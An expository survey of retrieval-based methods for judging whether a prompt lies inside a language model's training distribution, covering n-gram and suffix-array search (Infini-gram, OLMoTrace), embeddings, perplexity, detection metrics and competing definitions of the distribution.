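# Using retrieval to tell whether a prompt lies inside a language model's training distribution

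## What a test for unfamiliar prompts measures

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers build it mostly by pretraining, which means having it predict each piece of text in an enormous body of writing, the training corpus, from what came before, and adjusting it where its predictions are poor. The model usually does well on prompts that resemble the corpus, but it may do worse on prompts unlike anything in it, often with no outward sign. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to catch such prompts automatically. One family of methods uses retrieval, which here means searching the corpus for the prompt or for passages like it, and treats a poor match as a warning.

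The idea of an unfamiliar prompt is clearest for a model that does one job. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that learned to summarise news articles and then receives a cooking recipe. They also cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often produced "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary when given CNN articles. For that model, familiar text means BBC news. It is much less obvious what lies outside the training distribution of a general-purpose model that learned from a large part of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes this difficulty before turning to a toy corpus.

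### Three questions about one prompt

Take the prompt "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, put questions of this form to OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers published the training corpus. One can ask three different things about the prompt:

- Membership: did this text itself appear in the training corpus?
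- Familiarity: was similar text common there?
- Correctness: will the model answer "Brazil"?

Membership in the training corpus has a yes-or-no answer once a rule defines when two texts count as the same, including whether a copy that replaces "larger" with "bigger" counts. Familiarity comes in degrees and depends on how one defines similarity. Correctness depends on the model and how it is run, and is not a property of the corpus.

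People mostly test a prompt's familiarity because they hope it will help predict whether the model's answer is correct, and some evidence supports this. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that models answered factual questions more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned the same people, places and things as the question and its answer. It also reports evidence that the relation is causal.

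However, a model can fail to learn comparisons between countries that its training corpus mentions often. Chan and colleagues found 211.5 million mentions of France and 67.3 million of Brazil in the OLMo-2 corpus. Yet the versions of OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) never learned to make such comparisons during pretraining, and settled into favouring a country for its position in the prompt. The versions with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters did learn. All four were trained on the same corpus, so a score that uses only the corpus is the same for all four and cannot separate the models that can do the task from those that can't.

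A prompt can also use common phrasing for an uncommon task. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of thirteen, known as rot-13, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it." With a shift of two, it decoded the same sentence as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." Rot-13 is about 60 times more common in internet text than rot-2, but a search for matching phrases would rate the two instructions nearly alike because they differ by little more than a number.

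A model can answer a very familiar question wrongly because the facts have changed since its training data was collected. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, point out that a model whose training ended before 2023 may answer "Which team does Messi play for?" with Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami.

Novel wording need not cause failure. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in a text with nonsense strings and found that language models could still make sense of it. For example, a model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Before the paper went online, no search of a training corpus would have found that nonsense sentence. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described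 the rules of invented languages to several models without giving any examples of the desired output. They chose rules that conflict with the usual patterns of text. For every rule in these first results, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules most models did, though some models did far better than others.

Data can also be familiar to a model without having been in its training set. The clearest case comes from models that forecast series of numbers, not words. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) examines several such models, including TimesFM, whose training data consisted largely of Wikipedia page-view counts up to late 2023. The test used page-view counts from 2026, which can't have been in the training data, yet the model had an advantage only on Wikipedia series. The researchers interpret this as an effect of overlap between corpus and test, but they call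 it a hypothesis that their design supports, not a demonstrated mechanism. A text can also be in the training data and still be unfamiliar, as may happen with a village bus timetable that someone posted once, if the corpus contains almost nothing else like it.

A model's accuracy can change even when the prompt and the training data stay the same. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which six models answered five letter-counting questions, with 3,000 calls in each setting. They got 80.3% right with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with high reasoning. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had already reported a weaker version of this result with shift ciphers. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts with a standard prompt, and 32% on average when the prompt led it through the steps. No measure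 of how familiar a question is could have predicted both figures in either pair.

### From text to numbers

An automatic test has to express "similar" and "common" as numbers. Models read text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, but the examples here treat each word as one token. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. "Which country is larger" contains two 3-grams, "which country is" and "country is larger", and a program can count how often each occurs in a corpus.

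These counts include only exact matches, so they miss paraphrases such as "Is Brazil bigger than France?", which means the same as the original prompt but shares no two-word run with it. They can also include matches between questions with different meanings. For example, "Between France and Brazil, which team is stronger?" shares a run of five words with the original prompt.

Embeddings are meant to deal with this. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that are close together. We can then measure how far the prompt's vector is from the nearest vectors in the corpus. However, two prompts about the same pair of countries may get nearby vectors even though one asks for a fact and the other for a calculation.

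N-gram counts and embedding distances both look at the corpus. Another route goes through the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model reads "Brazil is very large" and gives the four tokens, each in view of the ones before it, these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Natural log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| is | 1/2 | −0.69 |
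| very | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| large | 1/4 | −1.39 |

The probability of the whole text is the product, 1/256. Products of many small numbers are unwieldy, so people add the logarithms instead, which gives −5.55, or about −1.39 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign flipped, so here it is e^1.39, or 4. The model predicted this text about as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Replacing "large" with "purple", which has a probability of 1/1,024, raises the perplexity to 16.

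Perplexity uses the average log-probability per token, so a long text doesn't look strange merely because it is long. Low perplexity means the model assigned the tokens high probability on average, but it doesn't always mean the text is familiar, because repetition can also lower perplexity.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector is a score plus a threshold. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) uses one of the simplest corpus scores. For English, the researchers counted how often each word appears in 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, an open collection of filtered web text that stands in for corpora they could not see. They dropped the 200 most frequent words and scored each prompt by the frequency of its rarest remaining word. Adding a frequency cutoff below which a prompt counts as unfamiliar would turn this score into a detector.

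Hofmann and colleagues give the formal version. Let p_ID(x) be the probability density of an input x under the distribution that produced some named set of familiar data. The input is OOD if

p_ID(x) < ε

for a chosen cut-off ε. Nobody knows that density for real text, so a detector computes a score s(x) and flags x when the score falls below a threshold γ. The score does not have to be a probability. Ideally it puts inputs in the same order as the density would.

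Other detectors flip the sign, so that a high score means unfamiliar, and the next example does the same. To evaluate a score without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar prompt scores higher than a random familiar one. For small sets, you can calculate it by counting pairs. Suppose two unfamiliar prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three familiar scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

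An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which two sets of texts were compared. Hofmann and colleagues tested an older detector, which measures how far a text's average embedding lies from the centre of the training data, on a summarisation model trained on BBC articles. The detector's AUROC was 0.99 when the unfamiliar texts were Reddit posts, but 0.69 when they were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

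The AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar prompts are, because it compares one unfamiliar prompt with one familiar prompt at a time. In use, however, their rarity strongly affects how many flags are correct. Suppose that 100 prompts in 10,000 are unfamiliar, and that a threshold catches 95% of them but also flags 20% of the familiar prompts. It then flags 95 unfamiliar prompts and 1,980 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct.

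Many papers instead set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the FPR95. The "positives" in this convention are the familiar inputs, so the FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar. On news summarisation, Hofmann and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 4.67% for their method, a large improvement on the 27.84% of the best rival they tested. Among the same imaginary 10,000 prompts, their method would still raise 495 false alarms while catching about 95 unfamiliar prompts, so roughly one flag in six would be right.

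### Retrieval as measurement, retrieval as help

In this field, "retrieval" more often refers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection such as Wikipedia and adds what it finds to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. A familiarity test returns a number without changing the prompt or the answer.

The two also need different collections. RAG needs accurate, current text, while a familiarity test needs the text the model was trained on, including its errors. For the Messi question, RAG over this week's sports pages would probably fix the answer, while a familiarity test would correctly rate the prompt as familiar.

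*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the OLMo-2 corpus both before and during the model's answer. Before the model answers, the system looks up how often the names in the question occur in the corpus, and if the average count is below 1,000, it fetches passages from Wikipedia. While the model writes, the system checks each new sentence for linked pairs of names that never occur within the same 1,000-token stretch of the corpus. If it finds such a pair, it fetches passages again and rewrites the sentence.

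On 2WikiMultihopQA, a benchmark of questions that take several facts to answer, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 gave exactly the right answer 32.7% of the time with this system, 25.3% with the best rival system and 20.1% with no retrieval. The rivals also retrieve text, so the 7.4-point lead over the best of them is better evidence of the counts' value than the 12.6-point lead over no retrieval, although the systems differ in other ways too. Min and colleagues also point out that a claim linking two names is probably invented if the names never occur together in the corpus, but that finding them together doesn't confirm the claim, because the corpus may connect them in a different way.

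A familiarity score can be useful for deciding when to fetch evidence even if its flags are wrong five times in six, because a needless search does little harm. Deciding when to abstain from answering requires a more accurate score. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested a familiarity score taken from inside the model rather than from a corpus. It performed comparably to other methods that decide before the model answers, but detectors that ran after the answer predicted errors better on average. Yang and colleagues put more emphasis on flagging unusual inputs for a person to check, for instance in medicine.

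Familiarity also matters when interpreting benchmark results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and then fail when the goals or the form of the interaction change.

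## What the training distribution of a web-trained model could be

Any test for out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts needs a distribution to compare them with. For classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the choice to the application but recommends that for most tasks "distribution" refer to the labels. An input is then OOD if it belongs to none of the categories in the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of a dinosaur picture, which is clearly OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Under this definition, no prompt would be OOD for a language model, because its only categories are the tokens in its vocabulary, and some token can follow any prompt.

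That leaves the distribution of the texts themselves, for which there are at least four candidates:

- The exact set: the texts in the training corpus and nothing else.
- The set with near-duplicates: those texts, plus any text that matches one of them closely enough.
- A smoothed density: a function that gives every possible text a value, high where training texts crowd together and low where they are sparse.
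- The process: whatever produced the corpus, which for web text means people writing pages, a crawler collecting them, filters discarding most of them, and developers giving some sources more weight than others.

These candidates disagree even about ordinary prompts, such as the earlier question "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?"

### The exact set and its near-duplicates

If the distribution is the exact set, the France–Brazil question is in-distribution only if someone published precisely those words and the page reached the corpus. The same question with the two countries swapped could be OOD. This definition is clear, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* concludes that the training data are the only samples that are unambiguously in-distribution. It cites a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in spaces with very many dimensions, such as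 the space of images, even ordinary test examples almost never lie in the region reachable by averaging training examples. But under this definition nearly everything people type is OOD, including prompts the model handles well, so being OOD is a poor warning signal.

Including near-duplicates requires a rule for how close a match must be, and most rules are based on shared runs of text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules that developers used to check for overlap between test questions and training data. OpenAI looked for a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for a shared run of 8 tokens for Llama 3. The Llama 3 rule is usually easier to satisfy, because English text has roughly four characters per token (the passages that Liu and colleagues used had about 1,000 characters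 and 250 tokens), so 50 characters is about 12 tokens. For example, two exam questions about unrelated subjects that both contain "which of the following is an example of" would match under an 8-token rule but not under a 50-character rule, because the phrase has eight words but only 39 characters.

The two rules happen to agree on the France–Brazil question. It has eight words and 51 characters, so both require practically the whole sentence.

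Rules like these miss most of the texts that pose the same problem in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for duplicates of test problems in the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. They searched a 1% sample of its pretraining text and all of its post-training data, which is used in later training stages. They used embeddings to find candidate matches and another language model to judge whether each candidate posed the same task as the test problem or gave away its solution. GPT-4's 50-character rule would have caught 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates for CodeForces, a set of programming-competition problems, and 0.3% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Together, all the standard methods they tried would have caught 10.9% and 0.6%.

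### Completing text that was never in the data

One possible response is to choose a better run length, and Liu and colleagues tested whether any run length n would work. They count a sequence x as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the dataset. If n is the full length of x, only exact copies count, and a smaller n allows looser matches. They deliberately require only one shared n-gram, which makes it harder for a text to qualify as a non-member and so more striking when a model can recite one.

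The researchers tested for recitation by giving a model the first half of a sequence and checking whether it reproduced the second half exactly when it always chose the most probable next token. Most sequences had 50 tokens.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. They trained models with the GPT-2 design from scratch, in four sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.
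2. They ran the recitation test on the opening 50 tokens of every training document. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these openings.
3. They deleted those sequences from the training data, using the n-gram rule to find them.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained and repeated the test.

When they deleted only exact copies (n = 50), the new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Stricter filters reduced this to about 1% at n = 5. But that filter, which deleted everything that shared a five-token run with one of the sequences, removed about 31% of the corpus, compared with about 0.05% for exact copies. So a five-token rule counts a lot of unrelated text as overlap, while a fifty-token rule misses text that the model has clearly learned.

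Many of the surviving sequences are boilerplate, so the 40% figure may make them seem more mysterious than they are. One is a question about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, on a surname website that uses the same wording for the English Ragsdale family. When the researchers searched the corpus for text within 20 edits of each of a few randomly chosen survivors, they found near-duplicates every time. The survivors of the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues report no case of what they call creative generalisation, though their largest model was small by current standards.

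They then tried to defeat the definition. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters: part of a New York Times article, a tweet by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text and briefly trained existing models on them. The models were from the Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 families and had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

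Some ways of altering the text to evade the n-gram rule also kept the models from learning it. When the text was cut into overlapping chunks padded with random tokens, the models usually couldn't reassemble it from 25-token chunks, and only some could from 100-token chunks. Replacing scattered tokens with random ones worked much better. If at least one of every n consecutive tokens is replaced, no copy shares an n-gram with the original. Even the smallest model recited the tweet word for word after training on copies in which each token had a one-in-two chance of being replaced. Randomly flipping the case of letters also generally worked, because "THIS Is A stRing" breaks into different tokens from "This is a string". The researchers conclude that, for any reasonable n, one can build a dataset that teaches a model to recite a text without sharing an n-gram with it.

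Liu and colleagues believe the underlying fault is that the definition is based only on the finished dataset and leaves out information that enters through the way people prepared it. They don't blame the use of n-grams to measure similarity. For example, people need the original article to make 2,000 damaged copies of it.

This explanation is convincing for the damaged copies, but it fits the retraining experiment less well. Nobody planted anything in FineWeb-Edu, and a looser measure of similarity did find the near-duplicates. A measure that tolerated replaced tokens would probably catch many of the damaged copies too, since about half of the original tokens stay in place. The paper itself recommends using new similarity measures to define membership. Whichever explanation is right, the model may have learned something from a text even when a search finds no match for it.

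### From a set of texts to a density

A smoothed density allows degrees of familiarity instead of a yes-or-no rule, but a finite corpus is compatible with infinitely many densities. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes the true distribution of the data from the finite sample that a model learns from. If the sample contains a million different texts, the only distribution it determines by itself gives each of them a probability of one in a million and every other text zero, which amounts to the same yes-or-no rule as the exact set. Giving any probability to a new text requires further choices.

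One choice is how long to make the pieces the corpus is cut into. *LMD3* (2024), which estimates how dense a corpus is around a given prompt, notes that this choice can determine the outcome of the whole analysis and gives two extremes. If the entire corpus is a single piece, there is only one data point. If every token is its own piece, the density reduces to word frequencies. The France–Brazil question would then look very familiar because all its words are common, but so would a scrambled version of it, such as "larger Brazil is country between which and France".

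Another choice is the measure of similarity. Michel notes that text has no canonical one, so there is no straightforward way to measure the distance between two sentences, let alone two distributions. Embeddings provide a measure, but it may not predict how training on one text affects a model's performance on another. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on different sets of texts and tested it on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Training on duplicates of half the problems, including reworded duplicates, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on the non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were closest to those of the problems barely changed accuracy.

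Then there is the amount of smoothing. Suppose that the first two choices are settled and that the texts lie along a line, with more similar texts closer together. The corpus has four texts, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10. One prompt lies at 4 and another at 10.5, and the familiarity of a prompt is the number of training texts within a certain distance:

| Distance allowed | Texts near the prompt at 4 | Texts near the prompt at 10.5 |
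|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

The prompt at 10.5 is more familiar with the narrow window, but the prompt at 4 is more familiar with the wide one. We can't determine from the positions of the four texts which window is right. Practical methods usually replace the count with a function that decreases gradually with distance, but researchers still have to choose how quickly it decreases. They can pick the setting that best predicts something else, such as the model's accuracy. That's a sensible way to build a predictor, but the result then depends partly on accuracy and not just on the corpus.

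### The process behind the corpus

Under the remaining candidate definition, a prompt is inside the training distribution if it could have come from the same source as the corpus. The France–Brazil question almost certainly could have, since quizzes and homework pages contain many questions like it. It doesn't matter whether this particular question appeared in the corpus.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the training distribution formally. It assumes that the world contains some distribution over documents, D_L, and that the training data are n documents drawn independently from it. The paper acknowledges that real distributions change over time and that real training data contain duplicates and are not independent draws. This simplification does no harm to the paper's proof, which aims to show that some hallucination is unavoidable even under ideal conditions.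 It matters more for a detector, which has to classify a particular prompt as inside or outside the distribution.

Defining the distribution as the process requires specifying a date. The 2026 page-view counts in the TimesFM test are OOD if the distribution is the exact set, but arguably in-distribution if it is the process and the process continues after 2023.

The process also includes everything the developers did. Keeping only educational pages changes the distribution, and so does repeating Wikipedia several times. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the training mixture is usually opaque and uncontrolled, which makes it hard to say which kinds of text it covers. Even with full documentation, nobody could calculate the probability that this process would produce a given sentence. The closest available substitute is the probability that the trained model assigns to the sentence,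 but that estimate comes from the system whose reliability is in doubt.

### How experimenters get round the problem

Researchers who need OOD examples have to choose them without an agreed definition. *LMD3* treats a passage as in-distribution if it was copied from the training corpus, and as OOD otherwise. The corpus is a deduplicated version of the Pile, an open collection of text. The OOD prompts include the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and 10,000 questions from OpenOrca, a collection of questions with reference answers.

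This makes the labels easy to assign, but they carry little information about a large model, because every newly written sentence counts as OOD, however ordinary. Comparing the two groups is also risky. Random passages of web text differ from exam questions in format and subject as well as origin, so a score may separate them only because of the question format. A passage copied from the corpus is also its own nearest neighbour there, so a detector based on the closest match could separate the groups perfectly without measuring familiarity in any useful sense.

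The alternative is to train a model on text with a known gap. *At the Edge of Understanding* does this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The researchers trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 650 million tokens of these stories. The model processed text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how a word broke into tokens. They then chose a share of the words in each test story and put one typo in each chosen word.

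To see how typos affected the model internally, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which should be active at once. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than in clean text. The researchers take this as a sign that the input is out of distribution (OOD). Their use of the term is much better grounded than most, because they name the training set and typos are plausibly absent from it. Still, they only say that they don't expect typos in stories written by GPT-4, and they don't report searching for any. Searching the 650 million tokens for typos would take little compute.

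The step from the small model to large ones is harder to justify. The researchers added the same typos to MMLU questions and again described the result as OOD:

| Model | Accuracy on clean questions | Accuracy with typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

These results show that the three models do worse on MMLU questions with typos than on clean ones. The drop was similar, though somewhat smaller, on a version of MMLU designed to avoid overlap with training data. The altered questions are OOD relative to clean MMLU questions, but the results don't show that typos lie outside the training distribution of any of these models. The web is full of misspelt words, so it doesn't have the gap that was built into TinyStories. Exam questions with typos may still be rare on the web, but someone would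 have to check that against a corpus.

Image researchers have created a known gap in web-scale training data by removing one kind of image and training a new model on the rest. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) selected a subset of LAION-400M, a collection of web images with captions, that contains only natural images, with no drawings or other renditions. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, performed noticeably worse on renditions when trained on this subset. The researchers conclude that people had overestimated how well CLIP handles unfamiliar styles, and that much of its apparent skill came from having seen similar examples. This approach keeps most of the variety of web data and leaves a verified gap. But it requires training a new model, so it tells us about the training method and not directly about a finished model whose corpus has no known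 gap.

### Whether anything ordinary is OOD for a web-trained model

Some researchers think the corpus is so broad that the idea of OOD text is hard to apply. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says that the immense size of training corpora makes it difficult to define what data a model has not used, and gives this as the main reason there is little OOD research specific to large language models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) goes further by assuming that a pretrained model estimates the distribution of all human language. If that were literally true, no human-written prompt would be outside the training distribution, though some would be very improbable.

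Empirical work supports the view that modern corpora are broad. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most of the distortions in an older robustness test for image models, such as blur and compression artefacts, are no longer out of distribution because web-scale datasets already contain them, so they had to design six new ones. For text, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate in meaning for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure is probably an underestimate, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining text and checked only the 100 closest matches in each dataset. MuSR problems, however, had no close neighbours in the searched data, and a manual check found no duplicates or even similar problems. Breadth evidently varies by subject, and short Python exercises are among the things people post most often.

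The opposing view is that familiar parts can form combinations that no corpus contains. *Skill-Mix* (2023) supports this with a counting argument. The test asks a model to write a short text on a given topic that uses k given language skills, such as metaphor. Suppose that a typical skill appears in a fraction p_s of sentences and a typical topic in a fraction p_t, and that the corpus has L sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of all possible combinations that appear in the corpus is at most about

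p_s^k × p_t × L

The share of combinations that the corpus can contain shrinks quickly as k grows, because each extra skill multiplies it by another small fraction. If a model succeeds on a larger share than that, some of the combinations it succeeds on must be new. With common skills removed, GPT-4 succeeded on about 12% of combinations of five skills and 8% of combinations of six. *Skill-Mix* claims that more than a third of the successes in each case were combinations that never appeared in training.

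That claim looks weak with five skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), a follow-up, estimates that a random combination of five skills and a topic has an 11% chance of appearing in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. If GPT-4 had succeeded on every combination in such a corpus, those would account for 11 points of its 12% success rate, and only about one in twelve of its successes would have to be on a new combination. The case is much stronger with six skills. The follow-up uses only skills that appear in less than 5% of text, so a sixth skill lowers the 11% to under 0.6%, and more than nine in ten successes would have to be new. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4's corpus, but even if it were ten times as large, nearly a third would have to be new. The weak point is the assumption that skills appear independently, since writers who use one rhetorical device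 may well be more likely to use another.

The two camps are mostly using different definitions. A text that combines six skills in a new way is outside the exact training set, and probably has no near-duplicate there either. But people who write for the web combine skills in new ways all the time, so the process that generated the training data could easily have produced it. Both camps can be right about the same text. Neither position shows whether the model will handle it well.

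Farquhar and Gal warn about this kind of confusion in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*. They argue that the standard definition, on which data are OOD if they come from a different distribution, is ambiguous and leads people to believe they have made general progress when it holds only in limited cases. They propose replacing it with four narrower types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Michel also finds the standard definition too broad to be useful, because it would cover a task in which every correct answer had become the wrong one.

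*From Approximation to Emergence* adds that, for language models, more can shift than the text of the prompt. It defines a benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges.

The term "training distribution" works best when someone specifies a smaller set of texts. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* does this, despite its sweeping assumption about human language. It treats the texts from one field used to finetune a model as in-distribution, and uses the original pretrained model to represent everything else. A hospital could use such a detector to notice that a prompt is unlike its medical records, but not to tell whether the prompt is unlike anything on the web.

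## Searching the corpus for exact strings

The most direct way to compare a prompt with a training corpus is to count how often its exact words occur there. Reading a trillion tokens for every prompt would be far too slow, so search tools build an index once and look strings up in it. The index could be a table of every n-gram and its count, but Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infini-gram* that such tables grow almost exponentially with n. A table of just the 5-grams in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* uses a suffix array instead, which can count strings of any length.

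### Counting with a suffix array

A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, in the alphabetical order of the suffixes themselves. For the toy text "aabaca", with positions numbered from 0, sorting gives:

| Starting position | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | c |
| 0 | aabaca | none |
| 1 | abaca | a |
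| 3 | aca | b |
| 2 | baca | a |
| 4 | ca | a |

The suffix array is the first column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Each occurrence of a string in the text starts a suffix, and alphabetical order puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The four suffixes that begin with "a" form one block at the top, so "a" occurs four times. To count a string's occurrences, a program only has to find the first and last rows of its block.

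The search program finds matching rows in the sorted index by binary search. It compares the target with the middle row, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. A trillion rows take about 40 steps, and doubling the corpus adds one more.

When a string does not occur in the text, a single search still finds the longest opening part of it that does. For example, "abc" does not occur in "aabaca", but alphabetically it belongs between the suffixes "abaca" and "aca". It shares its first two letters with "abaca" and only the first with "aca", and no other suffix can share more than these two neighbours do. The longest opening part of "abc" that occurs in the text is therefore "ab".

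### From six letters to trillions of tokens

Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, sorts tokens instead of letters. It stores each token in two bytes and each entry of the suffix array in five, so the index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up about 10 TB. Building it took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting an n-gram takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and hardly longer for 1,000 tokens than for ten. The index stays on disk, so queries need no GPUs and little memory.

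Liu and colleagues also use the counts to predict the next token, and this requires a rule for contexts that never occur in the corpus. They drop tokens from the start of the context until what is left has at least one match. If s is the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus, the probability of the next token w is

P(w | context) = count(s followed by w) / count(s)

This procedure is a form of backoff. Suppose the corpus is "aabaca" and the context is "cab". The corpus doesn't contain "cab" but does contain "ab", so s is "ab". The string "ab" occurs once, followed by "a", so the method predicts "a" with a probability of 1. The effective n is the length of s plus one for the predicted token, which is 3 in this example.

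The effective n shows how long a match to expect for ordinary text. The researchers measured it on documents from the Pile's validation set. They searched for matches in the Pile's training set, about 360 billion tokens, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the validation set. The mean effective n was 9.1. The median was 7, so at half or more of the positions, the longest match ending there had at most six tokens.

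An unseen run of ten tokens is therefore normal and does not show that a prompt is outside the training distribution. The held-out documents came from the same sources as the indexed ones, so they are in-distribution if the distribution is defined as the process that produced the Pile. Matches would be longer in a larger corpus, or in one with more near-copies of the test documents, so anyone setting a threshold should first measure how ordinary held-out text scores against the same corpus.

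Long matches do carry some information. Infini-gram gave the correct next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens overall, but for more than 75% where the effective n was at least 16. It was good at finishing common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr", but poor at recalling facts, such as how a name begins. A long match is better evidence that the wording is predictable than that the corpus contains the fact a question asks for.

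The effective n also depends on whether a person or a model wrote the text. Liu and colleagues had language models continue the same documents by always choosing the most probable token, and the effective n was higher for these continuations than for human writing. A prompt written by another model might therefore look more familiar than a person's prompt on the same topic.

### Smaller indexes and faster tracing

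Infini-gram's index is larger than the text it covers, which makes it expensive for the biggest web collections. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the index to 44% of the size of the text by using an FM-index, a structure common in genetics. The FM-index keeps only a sample of the suffix array (every 32nd entry, in their version) and a compressed form of the last column in the table above.

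The program can count a string using just that column, working from the string's last character to its first. To count "ba" in "aabaca", it starts with the four suffixes that begin with "a" and checks which character comes before each. One has a "b" before it, so "ba" occurs once. The program repeats this step for each additional character, so the time grows with the string's length. Counting a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds, while counting one of 1,000 took 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. The program can also return the documents that contain a string, but it has to rebuild their text character by character, which took up to 4.5 seconds for 3,000 characters. Accepting these slower searches let the researchers index 46 TB of text in 50 days on one machine.

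*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is designed to show where a model's wording may have come from. It indexes all of OLMo-2 32B's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens, including 1.6 billion from post-training. For each position in the model's answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs in this data. This takes only one search per position, because the index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, and the longest match is always with one of the two entries next to where the answer's text would fall. The program then discards runs that lie inside longer ones, keeps the most distinctive of the rest and fetches up to ten documents for each.

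OLMoTrace shows the user the answer with the matching passages highlighted, next to a list of the retrieved documents. The search averaged 4.46 seconds per answer on a set of 98 answers with an average length of 458 tokens, running on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 TB of solid-state disk. The same method would work on a prompt. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it.

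### Turning counts into a score

A prompt contains many n-grams, and a detector needs one number. One option is the share of them that occur in the corpus at all. Xu and colleagues use this to check whether benchmark questions have leaked onto the web. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new one at every word, and compute

η = (strings found at least once) / (all strings)

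They call a question clean if η is below 20% and dirty if it is at least 80%. In DCLM-baseline, an open corpus of filtered web text, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty. η works poorly for short prompts. The France–Brazil question has room for only one 50-character string that starts at a word, so its η is either 0% or 100%.
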